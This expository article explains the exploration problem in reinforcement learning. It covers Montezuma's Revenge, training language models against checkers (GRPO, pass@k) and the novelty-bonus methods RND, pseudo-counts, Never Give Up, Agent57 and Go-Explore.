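# Exploration in hard games and in reinforcement learning for language models

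## Sparse rewards, sampled answers and pass@k

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well it did. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In the 2010s, researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs that played Go and Atari video games, often better than people. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have also used it at large scale to train language models to solve mathematical problems and write code.

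In both uses, the algorithm can only strengthen successes that the agent happens to produce, so it has nothing to strengthen when the agent never succeeds at a task. The exploration problem is how to get the first successes. It delayed progress on certain video games for years, and since 2025 researchers have debated whether it also limits what language models can gain from this kind of training.

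### Policies, rewards and rollouts

The basic vocabulary comes from games. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as the picture on the screen), takes one of the available actions, and gets back a reward and a new observation (Lintunen and Machado, 2026, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*). This repeats until the episode ends, for instance at "game over", and then the agent starts again. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as one episode of a game.

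An agent can repeat behaviour that has earned reward, which is exploitation, or try behaviour whose reward it does not yet know, which is exploration. If it exploits too much, it gets stuck with the first thing that worked, and if it explores too much, it seldom collects the rewards it has already found. For a long time, the usual compromise in practice was a crude rule called epsilon-greedy, under which the agent takes a random action with some small probability and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, observed that most practical methods still relied on simple rules of this sort.

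Random deviations work well enough when rewards are frequent, but they fail when the first reward requires a long and exact sequence of actions. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which an agent walks along a cliff divided into N states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. A random agent needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach it, which is about a thousand steps for 10 states, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. Until then, every episode returns zero reward, so the agent can't learn which moves were right.

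### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known case of this difficulty is Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game that Parker Brothers published in 1984. The player guides a character through rooms full of ladders, ropes and traps, collecting keys and jewels. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player gets no reward until reaching a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, and climb a further ladder. Salimans and Chen write the chance of getting the key as a product of the chances of getting past each obstacle. If an agent had one chance in ten at each of five obstacles (an invented figure), it would get the key once in 100,000 tries. They report that uniformly random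 actions in the actual game produce a reward about once in half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar rate for the key, once every few hundred thousand steps, and adds that a random agent gets out of the first room only once every few million.

After that, rewards can still be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play, as Burda and colleagues note. They can also mislead an agent. The level has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but disappears when used. The room that ends the level is behind two locked doors, so the player has to save two keys for them and walk past easier doors that would give points immediately. An agent that uses each key at the first door it meets scores more points early on but cannot finish the level. By Lintunen and Machado's count, finishing takes at least three of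 the four keys and visits to at least 15 of the 24 rooms.

A hard-exploration game is one whose rewards are so rare or misleading that random play seldom finds them. A random agent does eventually get the first key, so the difficulty is how many attempts it takes, and the same is true of language models.

### Training a language model against a checker

Writing text can be described in the same terms as playing a game. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action as the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy is the language model, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The environment only adds the chosen token to the end of the text. An episode stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit, and a rollout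 is one sampled answer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether a language model's answer is right. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under study. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, the program may compare the final answer with a known one; for code, it may run tests. In this basic form nobody marks the intermediate steps, so a hard problem resembles the first room of Montezuma's Revenge in that an argument of several thousand tokens receives only a single 0 or 1 at the end.

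Training proceeds in rounds. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, typically 8 or 16, and the checker marks them. The training rule turns the marks into advantages. The optimiser then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. *DAPO* (2025), an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 answers per batch.

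An answer's advantage measures how much better it is than the average for its prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the simplest version it is the reward minus the group mean:

A_i = R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most common method, also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not that token helped. The numbers for a group of eight are as follows.

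| Correct answers out of 8 | Reward minus mean: correct / wrong | GRPO, after dividing: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters for rare successes. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out the effect on the update from one prompt, which points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones. The update's size scales with the group's standard deviation under GRPO and with its square under Dr. GRPO. When one answer in eight is correct, the multipliers are 0.33 for GRPO and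 0.11 for Dr. GRPO, while for an even split they are 0.5 and 0.25. Relative to an even split, GRPO therefore gives a lone success more weight than Dr. GRPO does.

A group with no correct answer produces no update in either version. If all eight rewards are 0, their mean is 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations avoid dividing by zero, usually by adding a small constant.) The update is an average of the advantages, each multiplied by the direction of weight change that would make that answer more likely, so it is zero too. *DAPO* scores a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't help, because the mean of an all-wrong group is then −1 and every advantage is still 0. A group of all-correct answers also produces no update, but in that case the model already solves the problem.

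How often this happens depends on p, the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. A group of G independent answers will be all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With G = 8, this probability is about 66% for a problem the model solves one time in twenty, 92% for one time in a hundred, and over 99% for one time in a thousand. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. *DAPO* discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong answers. This makes each batch more informative, but it also removes from training any problem that the model never solves.

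Some training setups add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and this penalty still applies when every answer in a group is wrong, though it carries no information about the right answer. More importantly, all prompts train the same weights, so training on easier problems may raise the model's chances on a harder one until it samples a correct answer and the harder prompt starts to contribute. How often this happens is a large part of the dispute.

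### Measuring success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers use it because average accuracy is roughly zero both for a problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries and for one it never solves. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

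Since p is unknown, one has to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and we want pass@3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them avoid both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. A tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula, which gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias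 runs towards too low a figure, whereas the formula with combinations is right on average.

According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the pass@k estimate assumes that the n answers are independent draws from the model and that n is reasonably large relative to k. The score also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one of them has to be right.

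The same paper introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code, which solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The extra successes are of limited use to someone who has no tests to identify the working program. In RLVR, the checker identifies the successful answers, and pass@G is the chance that a group of G answers contains at least one. Liu and colleagues therefore used pass@8 to judge whether a base model could explore well enough to benefit from training.

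### Whether the base model sets the limit

By late 2018, Burda and colleagues had overcome the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent beat the average human score without seeing any human play because it had a better way of seeking out unfamiliar situations. Could language models make similar progress, or does the base model determine what training can reach?

One reason for doubt, which Yue and colleagues point out, is that game agents often begin from scratch, while RLVR begins with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. The space of possible answers is also far larger than the space of moves in an Atari game, so random text would almost never earn a reward. The base model's existing knowledge makes the first successes possible and also determines where the model searches for more.

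The relevant quantity is coverage, the probability the base model gives to correct solutions, which determines how many samples it takes to find one. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even picking tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Saying that a problem is within coverage therefore means little without a sampling budget. If the base model solves a problem once in a million answers, training with groups of 16 would find a success about once in 62,500 visits to that prompt. The odds per answer are not very different from the odds per step of getting the first key in the game, but a step is one joystick movement, whereas an answer under *DAPO*'s settings can be up to 20,480 tokens long.

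Sharpening means making the model produce more often the solutions that the base model could already produce. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises thirtyfold, but pass@256 barely changes because it was already above 99%. The gain is real for users who want a right answer on the first try. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR does little besides sharpening. Their main evidence is that the base models in their tests overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts.

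If they are right, training has an exploration ceiling, a limit that arises because the model learns only from successes it samples. This ceiling would affect the scaling runway, which is how much longer adding reinforcement-learning compute can keep producing fast gains. If training only sharpened the model, the runway would end once the model reliably solved the problems within its base model's coverage. A longer runway would require successes outside that coverage, which the model would have to reach through better exploration or by working up from easier problems.

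## Novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

A novelty bonus is extra reward that a learner receives for reaching states unlike those it has seen. In Montezuma's Revenge, it gives the training algorithm something to strengthen before any points arrive. An agent that has never touched the key can still earn a little for getting down the first ladder, and later for landing on the platform beyond it. The agent trains on the sum

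r = r_game + β × r_bonus

where β sets how much novelty is worth in points. The bonus has to shrink as a state becomes familiar, or the agent could collect it at the same spot for ever. So the designer needs a measure of familiarity, and finding one that works on a screen full of pixels took several years.

### From counts to pseudo-counts

The simplest measure of novelty is N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s. The agent receives a bonus of 1/√N(s), so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the margin of error in an agent's estimate of an action's average outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N tries. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent could still be about a state. For problems small enough to list every state in a table, theorists have proved limits on how far an agent with this bonus can fall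 short of the best policy.

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and if a skull has rolled one pixel further, the screen counts as a different state. Hardly any screen appears twice, so the visit count N(s) is zero for nearly every screen the agent meets. The bonus then treats them all as equally new and can't guide exploration. A useful count for a screen would also rise when the agent sees similar screens.

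Bellemare and colleagues derived such a count from a density model, which is a statistical model that assigns a probability to each possible screen on the basis of the screens so far. Suppose the model gives screen s the probability ρ. Train it on s one more time, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives s afterwards. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with N̂ visits to s among n̂ screens in total, the two probabilities would be

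ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Substituting this into the second gives n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This N̂ is the pseudo-count. It matches the ordinary count in cases where counting works. For example, if the agent has seen s once in 100 screens, then ρ = 1/100 and, after one more visit, ρ′ = 2/101. The numerator is 1/100 × 99/101 = 99/10,100 and the denominator is 2/101 − 1/100 = 99/10,100, so N̂ = 1.

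The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose the agent sees a new screen that resembles many earlier ones, and one update raises the screen's probability from 0.0100 to 0.0101 (the figures are invented). The small change indicates that the screen is familiar, and the pseudo-count is 99. For a screen from a new room, the probability might jump from 0.000001 to 0.001, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.001.

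Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, a game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. They had the agent alternate between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, and stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But it was only a fraction of the true count, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two positions was also wrong. The order of the counts matters more for a bonus than their exact values, but this inaccuracy later motivated other methods.

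In the main experiments the bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. The researchers added it to a version of DQN, the DeepMind agent that had learned many other Atari games from the screen alone. After 50 million frames, or under ten days of play at 60 frames per second, the agent with the bonus consistently moved through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with 2 for the same agent without it. By 100 million frames, one run consistently scored 6,600 points, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero.

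### Random network distillation

Pseudo-counts were hard to run at scale, and for two years other groups matched the 2016 result without beating it. Burda and colleagues wanted a bonus that needed little computation, even for many copies of the game at once. They started from a different kind of bonus, which measures familiarity by prediction error.

In the usual version, a network predicts the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the agent earns a reward equal to the size of the error. Errors shrink in situations the network has often trained on, so a large error suggests a new situation. But errors also stay large wherever the outcome is random. The standard example is a television showing static. The network can't learn to predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may keep watching it indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV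 problem.

Burda and colleagues ran into the noisy-TV problem in Montezuma's Revenge. To keep agents from memorising one fixed sequence of moves, they used sticky actions, which means that with probability 0.25 the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. An agent at the boundary between two rooms then can't predict whether its next step will take it across. Their agent with a prediction bonus learned to go back and forth between two rooms because the prediction error there never went away, and it finished with an average of 400 points.

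Random network distillation (RND) gives the network something else to predict. The method begins with a neural network whose weights are random and never change. This target network turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same ones. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens that the agent visits and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus for a screen is the squared difference between the two outputs:

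r_bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. If the screen resembles many earlier ones, the predictor has had practice and the difference is small. After each batch of play, the algorithm updates the policy using both rewards and trains the predictor on some of the new screens, so their bonus declines.

The predictor learns to copy the target on inputs like those it was trained on, but not on every possible input. If it copied the target everywhere, nothing would look new again. The researchers tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed and varying the second digit's share. The error on new images of that digit fell steadily as its share rose.

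RND avoids the noisy-TV problem at the room boundary because the target's output depends only on the current screen. The predictor can learn the right answer for both rooms the agent may land in. Real static would still be a problem because every picture would be a new input. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze in which each piece of wall took a random colour at every step. Their RND agent learned to avoid the walls, since touching one ended the episode, but it did not explore, because moving back and forth between two squares already produced an endless supply of new screens.

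The bonus was only one part of the design. Most training algorithms for games also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come, and use it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Burda and colleagues gave their network two value outputs, or heads, one for points and one for bonuses, and added the two estimates. This let them treat the two kinds of reward differently in two respects:

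- **Game over.** The estimate for points stops at the end of an episode, but the estimate for bonuses carries on into the next one. An agent that stands to lose all future novelty by dying becomes too cautious to attempt a risky jump towards an unseen room. Points can't work this way, because the agent could pick up an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.
- **Time horizon.** The discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay, was 0.999 for points and 0.99 for bonuses. Raising the factor for points from 0.99 to 0.999 improved scores greatly, while raising it for bonuses as well made them worse.

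When both the game reward and the novelty bonus stopped at game over, an agent with two value heads did no better than an agent with one. Letting the novelty bonus continue past game over increased the number of rooms the agent found, though average scores stayed similar.

### Scores, scale and the saved keys

The standard experiment ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for about 1.97 billion frames, roughly a year of play at normal speed. Like the RND agent, the comparison agents used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), but with either no bonus or the next-screen prediction bonus. These are the average final scores on six hard-exploration games.

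| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Prediction bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. When the researchers removed the game's points from training, agents that pursued only the novelty bonus still found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. These agents also scored points, because opening doors with keys earns points and leads to new rooms.

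In Pitfall, the agent has to travel a long way before the first positive reward, and neither RND nor PPO ever found one. In both this game and Montezuma's Revenge, once RND agents had collected the points they could get reliably, they began jumping back and forth over moving skulls and slipping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments keep earning a bonus because they are hard to survive and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

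The agent scored higher when it trained on more parallel copies of the game. The researchers compared 32, 128 and 1,024 copies, and trained the predictor on batches of the same size each time so that the bonus faded at the same rate. With more copies, the policy had more experience to learn how to reach a new place before the bonus there disappeared. An agent with 32 copies and a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier screens, averaged 7,570 points after 1.6 billion frames. With 1,024 copies, the average at the end of training was 10,070, about a third higher, after about 16 billion frames, ten times as many. Individual runs varied widely, partly because a single early choice, such as whether to leave the first room to the left or the right, affected much of the rest of the run.

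The agents rarely finished the level because that requires saving two keys for the last two doors. A novelty bonus would produce this behaviour only if saving a key earned enough extra novelty reward to make up for the points the agent could get by opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues found that it did not, and that the agent found the right strategy only occasionally, by chance. They concluded that RND can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over long stretches of play.

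### The same bonuses on one agent

On Montezuma's Revenge, the pseudo-count agent of 2016 averaged 3,700 points and the standard RND run of 2018 averaged 8,152. But the RND agent used a different learning algorithm, treated future reward differently, and trained on roughly twenty times as many frames, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much of the gain came from a better bonus.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared the bonuses by adding each in turn to the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. Every version trained for 200 million frames. A longer version of the paper, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), extended the test to 60 games. The next table gives its scores for four hard-exploration games,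 averaged over five runs. CTS is the density model from 2016, and PixelCNN is a later neural one. ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) is a prediction bonus that focuses on the parts of the screen the agent can influence. NoisyNets uses no bonus and instead adds random noise to the network's weights.

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Gravitar | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (epsilon-greedy) | 780 | 1,999 | 26,039 | 1,592 |
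| RND | 5,199 | 1,246 | 19,422 | 1,555 |
| Pseudo-count, CTS | 5,028 | 1,442 | 5,277 | 1,356 |
| Pseudo-count, PixelCNN | 4,652 | 1,338 | 12,211 | 1,537 |
| ICM | 2,796 | 1,333 | 26,364 | 1,556 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | 1,338 | 4,340 | 1,646 |

Novelty bonuses clearly work on Montezuma's Revenge. With the agent and the data held fixed, RND and CTS each multiply the score by more than six. However, RND, from 2018, scores hardly better than CTS, from 2016, so most of the apparent progress between them must have come from something other than the bonus.

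The comparison is weaker evidence against the complete RND system, because Taïga and colleagues used only the bonus formula and left out the RND paper's other techniques, which they acknowledge were critical to its final score. They also extended some runs to a billion frames, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND improved with the extra training. The other methods levelled off or declined, possibly because their bonuses had faded, although the researchers had tuned every method for the shorter runs.

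Outside Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped little. The agent without a bonus matched the others on most of the hard-exploration games and scored well above them on Gravitar. (Scores on Private Eye vary widely during training. The PixelCNN agent scored 26,765 after 100 million frames and less than half that after 200 million.) On Venture, the score depends heavily on the underlying agent. In the RND paper, the bonus raised PPO's score from 0 to 1,859, but Rainbow reaches 1,592 without a bonus. Venture and Gravitar were labeled "hard exploration" because DQN with random deviations failed at them, and a stronger learner removed much of the difficulty.

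Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. CTS raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 but lowered it on Elevator Action from 75,946 to 0. RND lowered the score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675. A bonus changes what the agent trains to maximise, so in games where points are easy to find, the agent can end up seeking new screens instead of points. The researchers had first chosen each bonus's settings on Montezuma's Revenge, following common practice. To check whether this explained the results, they retuned CTS and RND on five other games, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

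Taïga and colleagues offer one explanation for the weak results. Rainbow stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often than ordinary ones. If it finds a rare reward once by chance, it can learn from that success many times, so it has less need for a bonus that leads it back to the same place. This would account for games in which a random policy occasionally succeeds, but not for Pitfall, where every version scored slightly below zero and there was no success to replay.

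### Counting with coin flips

A pseudo-count requires a density model that outputs proper probabilities, never lowers the probability of a screen after seeing it again, and updates exactly once per visit. These conditions rule out many good models and the usual practice of training in batches. RND has no such restrictions, but its bonus isn't guaranteed to fall at any particular rate with repeated visits. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary network to output the count bonus directly.

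Suppose z is the average of n fair coin flips, each scored as +1 or −1. For n = 1, z is +1 or −1, so z² is always 1. For n = 2, the flips agree half the time, giving z² = 1, and cancel half the time, giving z² = 0, so z² averages 1/2. The flips cancel more as n grows, and in general z² averages 1/n, so n can be calculated from the average of z².

Each time the agent visits a state, the program draws a new list of d coin flips, each +1 or −1, and stores it with the state (d was 20 in the experiments). The coin-flip network then trains to predict the list from the state. It can't predict random flips correctly, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of all the lists stored with that state. After n visits, squaring the d outputs and averaging them therefore gives an estimate of 1/n, and the square root of that is the bonus, 1/√n. Similar states produce similar outputs,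 so the count generalises, much as a pseudo-count does.

In a simple grid world where the true counts were known, the coin-flip network's bonus closely matched the correct one. The PixelCNN pseudo-count gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times, and RND's bonus fell too steeply for familiar states. More accurate counts did not raise scores on the standard version of Montezuma's Revenge, where the coin-flip network, PixelCNN and RND performed about equally well, consistent with Taïga and colleagues' earlier findings.

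The difference appeared when Lobel and colleagues made the game less predictable by raising the probability of sticky actions above the usual 0.25. RND's results worsened faster than the coin-flip network's. This fits the statistical argument for the square root. If an action sometimes fails by chance, an agent learns little about where it leads from one or two tries, and will give up too early if its bonus has already vanished. The coin-flip network needs more memory, because it must store a long history of states with their flips. Its runs on Montezuma's Revenge reserved 160 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the other methods.

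### Never Give Up and Agent57

A bonus that fades permanently also leaves the agent with no reason to return to a familiar junction, even if it has tried only one of the exits. Never Give Up, a DeepMind agent from 2020, addresses this by adding a second measure of novelty that resets every episode.

During an episode, the agent stores a compressed description of every screen it visits. At each step, it compares the current description with its ten nearest neighbours in this memory and sums the similarities to estimate how often it has seen the screen. It earns a bonus of about one over the square root of this estimate. The memory empties when the episode ends, so the agent can earn a large bonus again for entering a familiar room, but returning to that room within the same episode earns less. The bonus is then multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5, set by the RND error, to favour places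 that are new over the whole of training.

The compressed description determines what counts as new. A network learns to produce it by predicting which action led from one screen to the next. Anything the agent's actions do not affect is useless for this prediction, so the network tends to drop it. In the maze with changing wall colours, the RND agent moved back and forth between two squares, while the agent with this description searched each corridor to its end and then backtracked.

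Since the episodic bonus never disappears, the agent also needs a way to stop exploring. Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies within one network, each with a different weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. They report the scores of the policy with weight 0, which is trained only to maximize points. It can still use what the shared network has learned from the policies with higher weights.

Training took 35 billion frames, about 18 years of play. The table compares the result with those of RND trained on fewer frames, using figures from Taïga and colleagues, Burda and colleagues, and the *Never Give Up* paper. R2D2 is the learning algorithm that Never Give Up builds on.

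| Agent | Frames | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with RND bonus | 0.2 billion | 5,199 | −2 |
| RND, standard run | 2 billion | 8,152 | −3 |
| RND, 1,024 copies | 16 billion | 10,070 | not given |
| R2D2 with RND bonus | 35 billion | 10,400 | −0.5 |
| Never Give Up | 35 billion | 10,400 | 8,400 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the new bonus made no difference to the final score, because R2D2 with plain RND did equally well on the same budget. The agents in the table differ in many ways, so it is only a rough guide to scaling, but the score only doubled with 175 times as many frames. The advance came on Pitfall, where Never Give Up was the first agent to score above zero without human demonstrations or special access to the game's internal state. It crossed 14 rooms before its first reward and visited 46 per episode on average. Scores still varied a lot between runs,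 and a simpler version with one policy and no RND factor scored higher, at 15,200.

Badia and colleagues also addressed the problem of the saved keys in a separate experiment. They replaced the learned description of the screen with five facts read from the game's memory: the player's two coordinates, the room, the level and the number of keys in hand. They also emptied the episodic memory only after every third episode, so the agent earned a bonus for doing something different in the second and third episodes. Because the description included the number of keys, holding two keys in a room counted as a different situation from holding none. The agent tried a different combination of keys and doors in each episode. By the end of training, it averaged 14,660 points in the first episode and 34,040 in the third, and it reached the second level consistently.

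With the learned description, the agent did not vary its use of the keys. So the obstacle that Burda and colleagues had identified was not entirely a matter of planning. A novelty bonus can reward saving a key if the measure of novelty includes the key. But the experiment depended on people choosing the right five facts, which gave the agent much of the insight it was supposed to find itself.

The same DeepMind group designed its next agent to do well across a wider range of games. Never Give Up had beaten the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 standard Atari games but did poorly on several where R2D2 was strong. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) traced part of the problem to having one network estimate both points and bonuses. They illustrate this with a room that is empty except for one coin, which ends the episode when picked up. A policy that maximizes points should go straight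 to the coin, while an exploring policy should avoid it and visit every other square. As the weight on the bonus increased, a single network failed to learn to go straight to the coin. Agent57 uses two networks, one for each kind of reward, which made it much less sensitive to the weight.

The second change was to how the agent divides its time. Never Give Up gives each of its 32 policies an equal share of play, whether or not a game calls for exploration. In Agent57, a simple controller picks a policy at the start of each episode, favouring those that have recently scored the most points but still trying the others. The policies also differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards, so the controller can shift from exploring with a short horizon early in training to playing with a longer one later, as it did in Gravitar and some other games.

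Agent57 was the first reinforcement-learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed the benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye were among the six that took longer. Skiing took the longest, at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. Skiing is difficult for a different reason. The agent learns only at the bottom of the slope how much time it lost at each gate, so it needs to connect early mistakes with a late penalty.

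The human benchmark on Montezuma's Revenge is 4,753 points, but a player who finishes the first level can go on to score far more. Before either DeepMind agent appeared, Go-Explore had reached about 400,000 points by returning to promising states and exploring from there.

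## Go-Explore and the return to known states

An agent with a novelty bonus starts every episode at the beginning of the game and has to play its way back to the edge of what it has explored. Go-Explore, a family of algorithms from Uber AI Labs, keeps a record of the places it has reached and starts each new search from one of them. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) described the first version, and *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more games and to a simulated robot.

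### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that two failures limited novelty bonuses on the hardest games. The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising area. They imagine an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting bonuses along the way. Then a few random moves take it into the east maze, where all the bonuses are still available, and it explores that one to the end. Nothing now leads it back to the unexplored half of the west maze, because the bonus on the path there has faded and the network, after long training on the east maze, no longer produces the moves that led west. Letting old bonuses grow back would not solve this, because the same sequence could repeat.

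The second failure is derailment, in which the agent still has a reason to return to a distant place but its own random exploration stops it from arriving. Suppose, hypothetically, that reaching a room takes 300 exact actions and the agent replaces each action with a fatal random one 5% of the time. It will reach the room about once in five million attempts. At a rate of 1%, it arrives in about 5% of attempts, but then it takes only one random action in a hundred and hardly explores the room. Lowering the rate from a high starting value during training has the same drawback, because the rate is low by the time the agent can reach the room.

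The agent should therefore act predictably on the way to a known state and randomly after it arrives. A policy could in principle learn this by being confident in familiar rooms and uncertain in new ones, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data.

### The archive of cells

Go-Explore first returns to a state it has already reached, then explores from there. It keeps these states in an archive, and because there are too many distinct screens to store, it groups similar ones into cells. The 2019 version converts each screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 × 8 pixels and rounds the brightness to eight levels. Screens that are then identical belong to the same cell.

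The right amount of shrinking differs between games. If every screen gets its own cell, the archive becomes unmanageable, and if all screens share one, the search has nowhere new to go. The 2021 version therefore adjusts the width, height and number of grey levels as it plays. It tries out settings on a sample of recent screens and gives each setting the score

H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the sample falls into and T is the desired number. H measures how evenly the screens spread over the cells, with 1 for a perfectly even spread. If n equals T, the denominator is 1. With four times too many cells it is 2, which halves the score.

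For each cell, the archive holds the actions that led there, a saved copy of the game at that moment, the points collected and the length of the route. The search then repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a cell.** The chance of picking a cell is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier searches that passed through it. A cell with C = 3 has weight 0.5, and one with C = 99 has weight 0.1. This is almost the same formula as the count bonus, but here it decides where to start and adds nothing to the reward.
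2. **Return to it.** The program loads the saved game. Replaying the stored actions would also work, because the game is deterministic during this phase, but loading reduces the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.
3. **Explore.** The program takes 100 random actions. Each one repeats the previous action with probability 95%, so the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. **Update the archive.** The program adds any cell it has not seen before. If it reaches a known cell with more points, or with the same points by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

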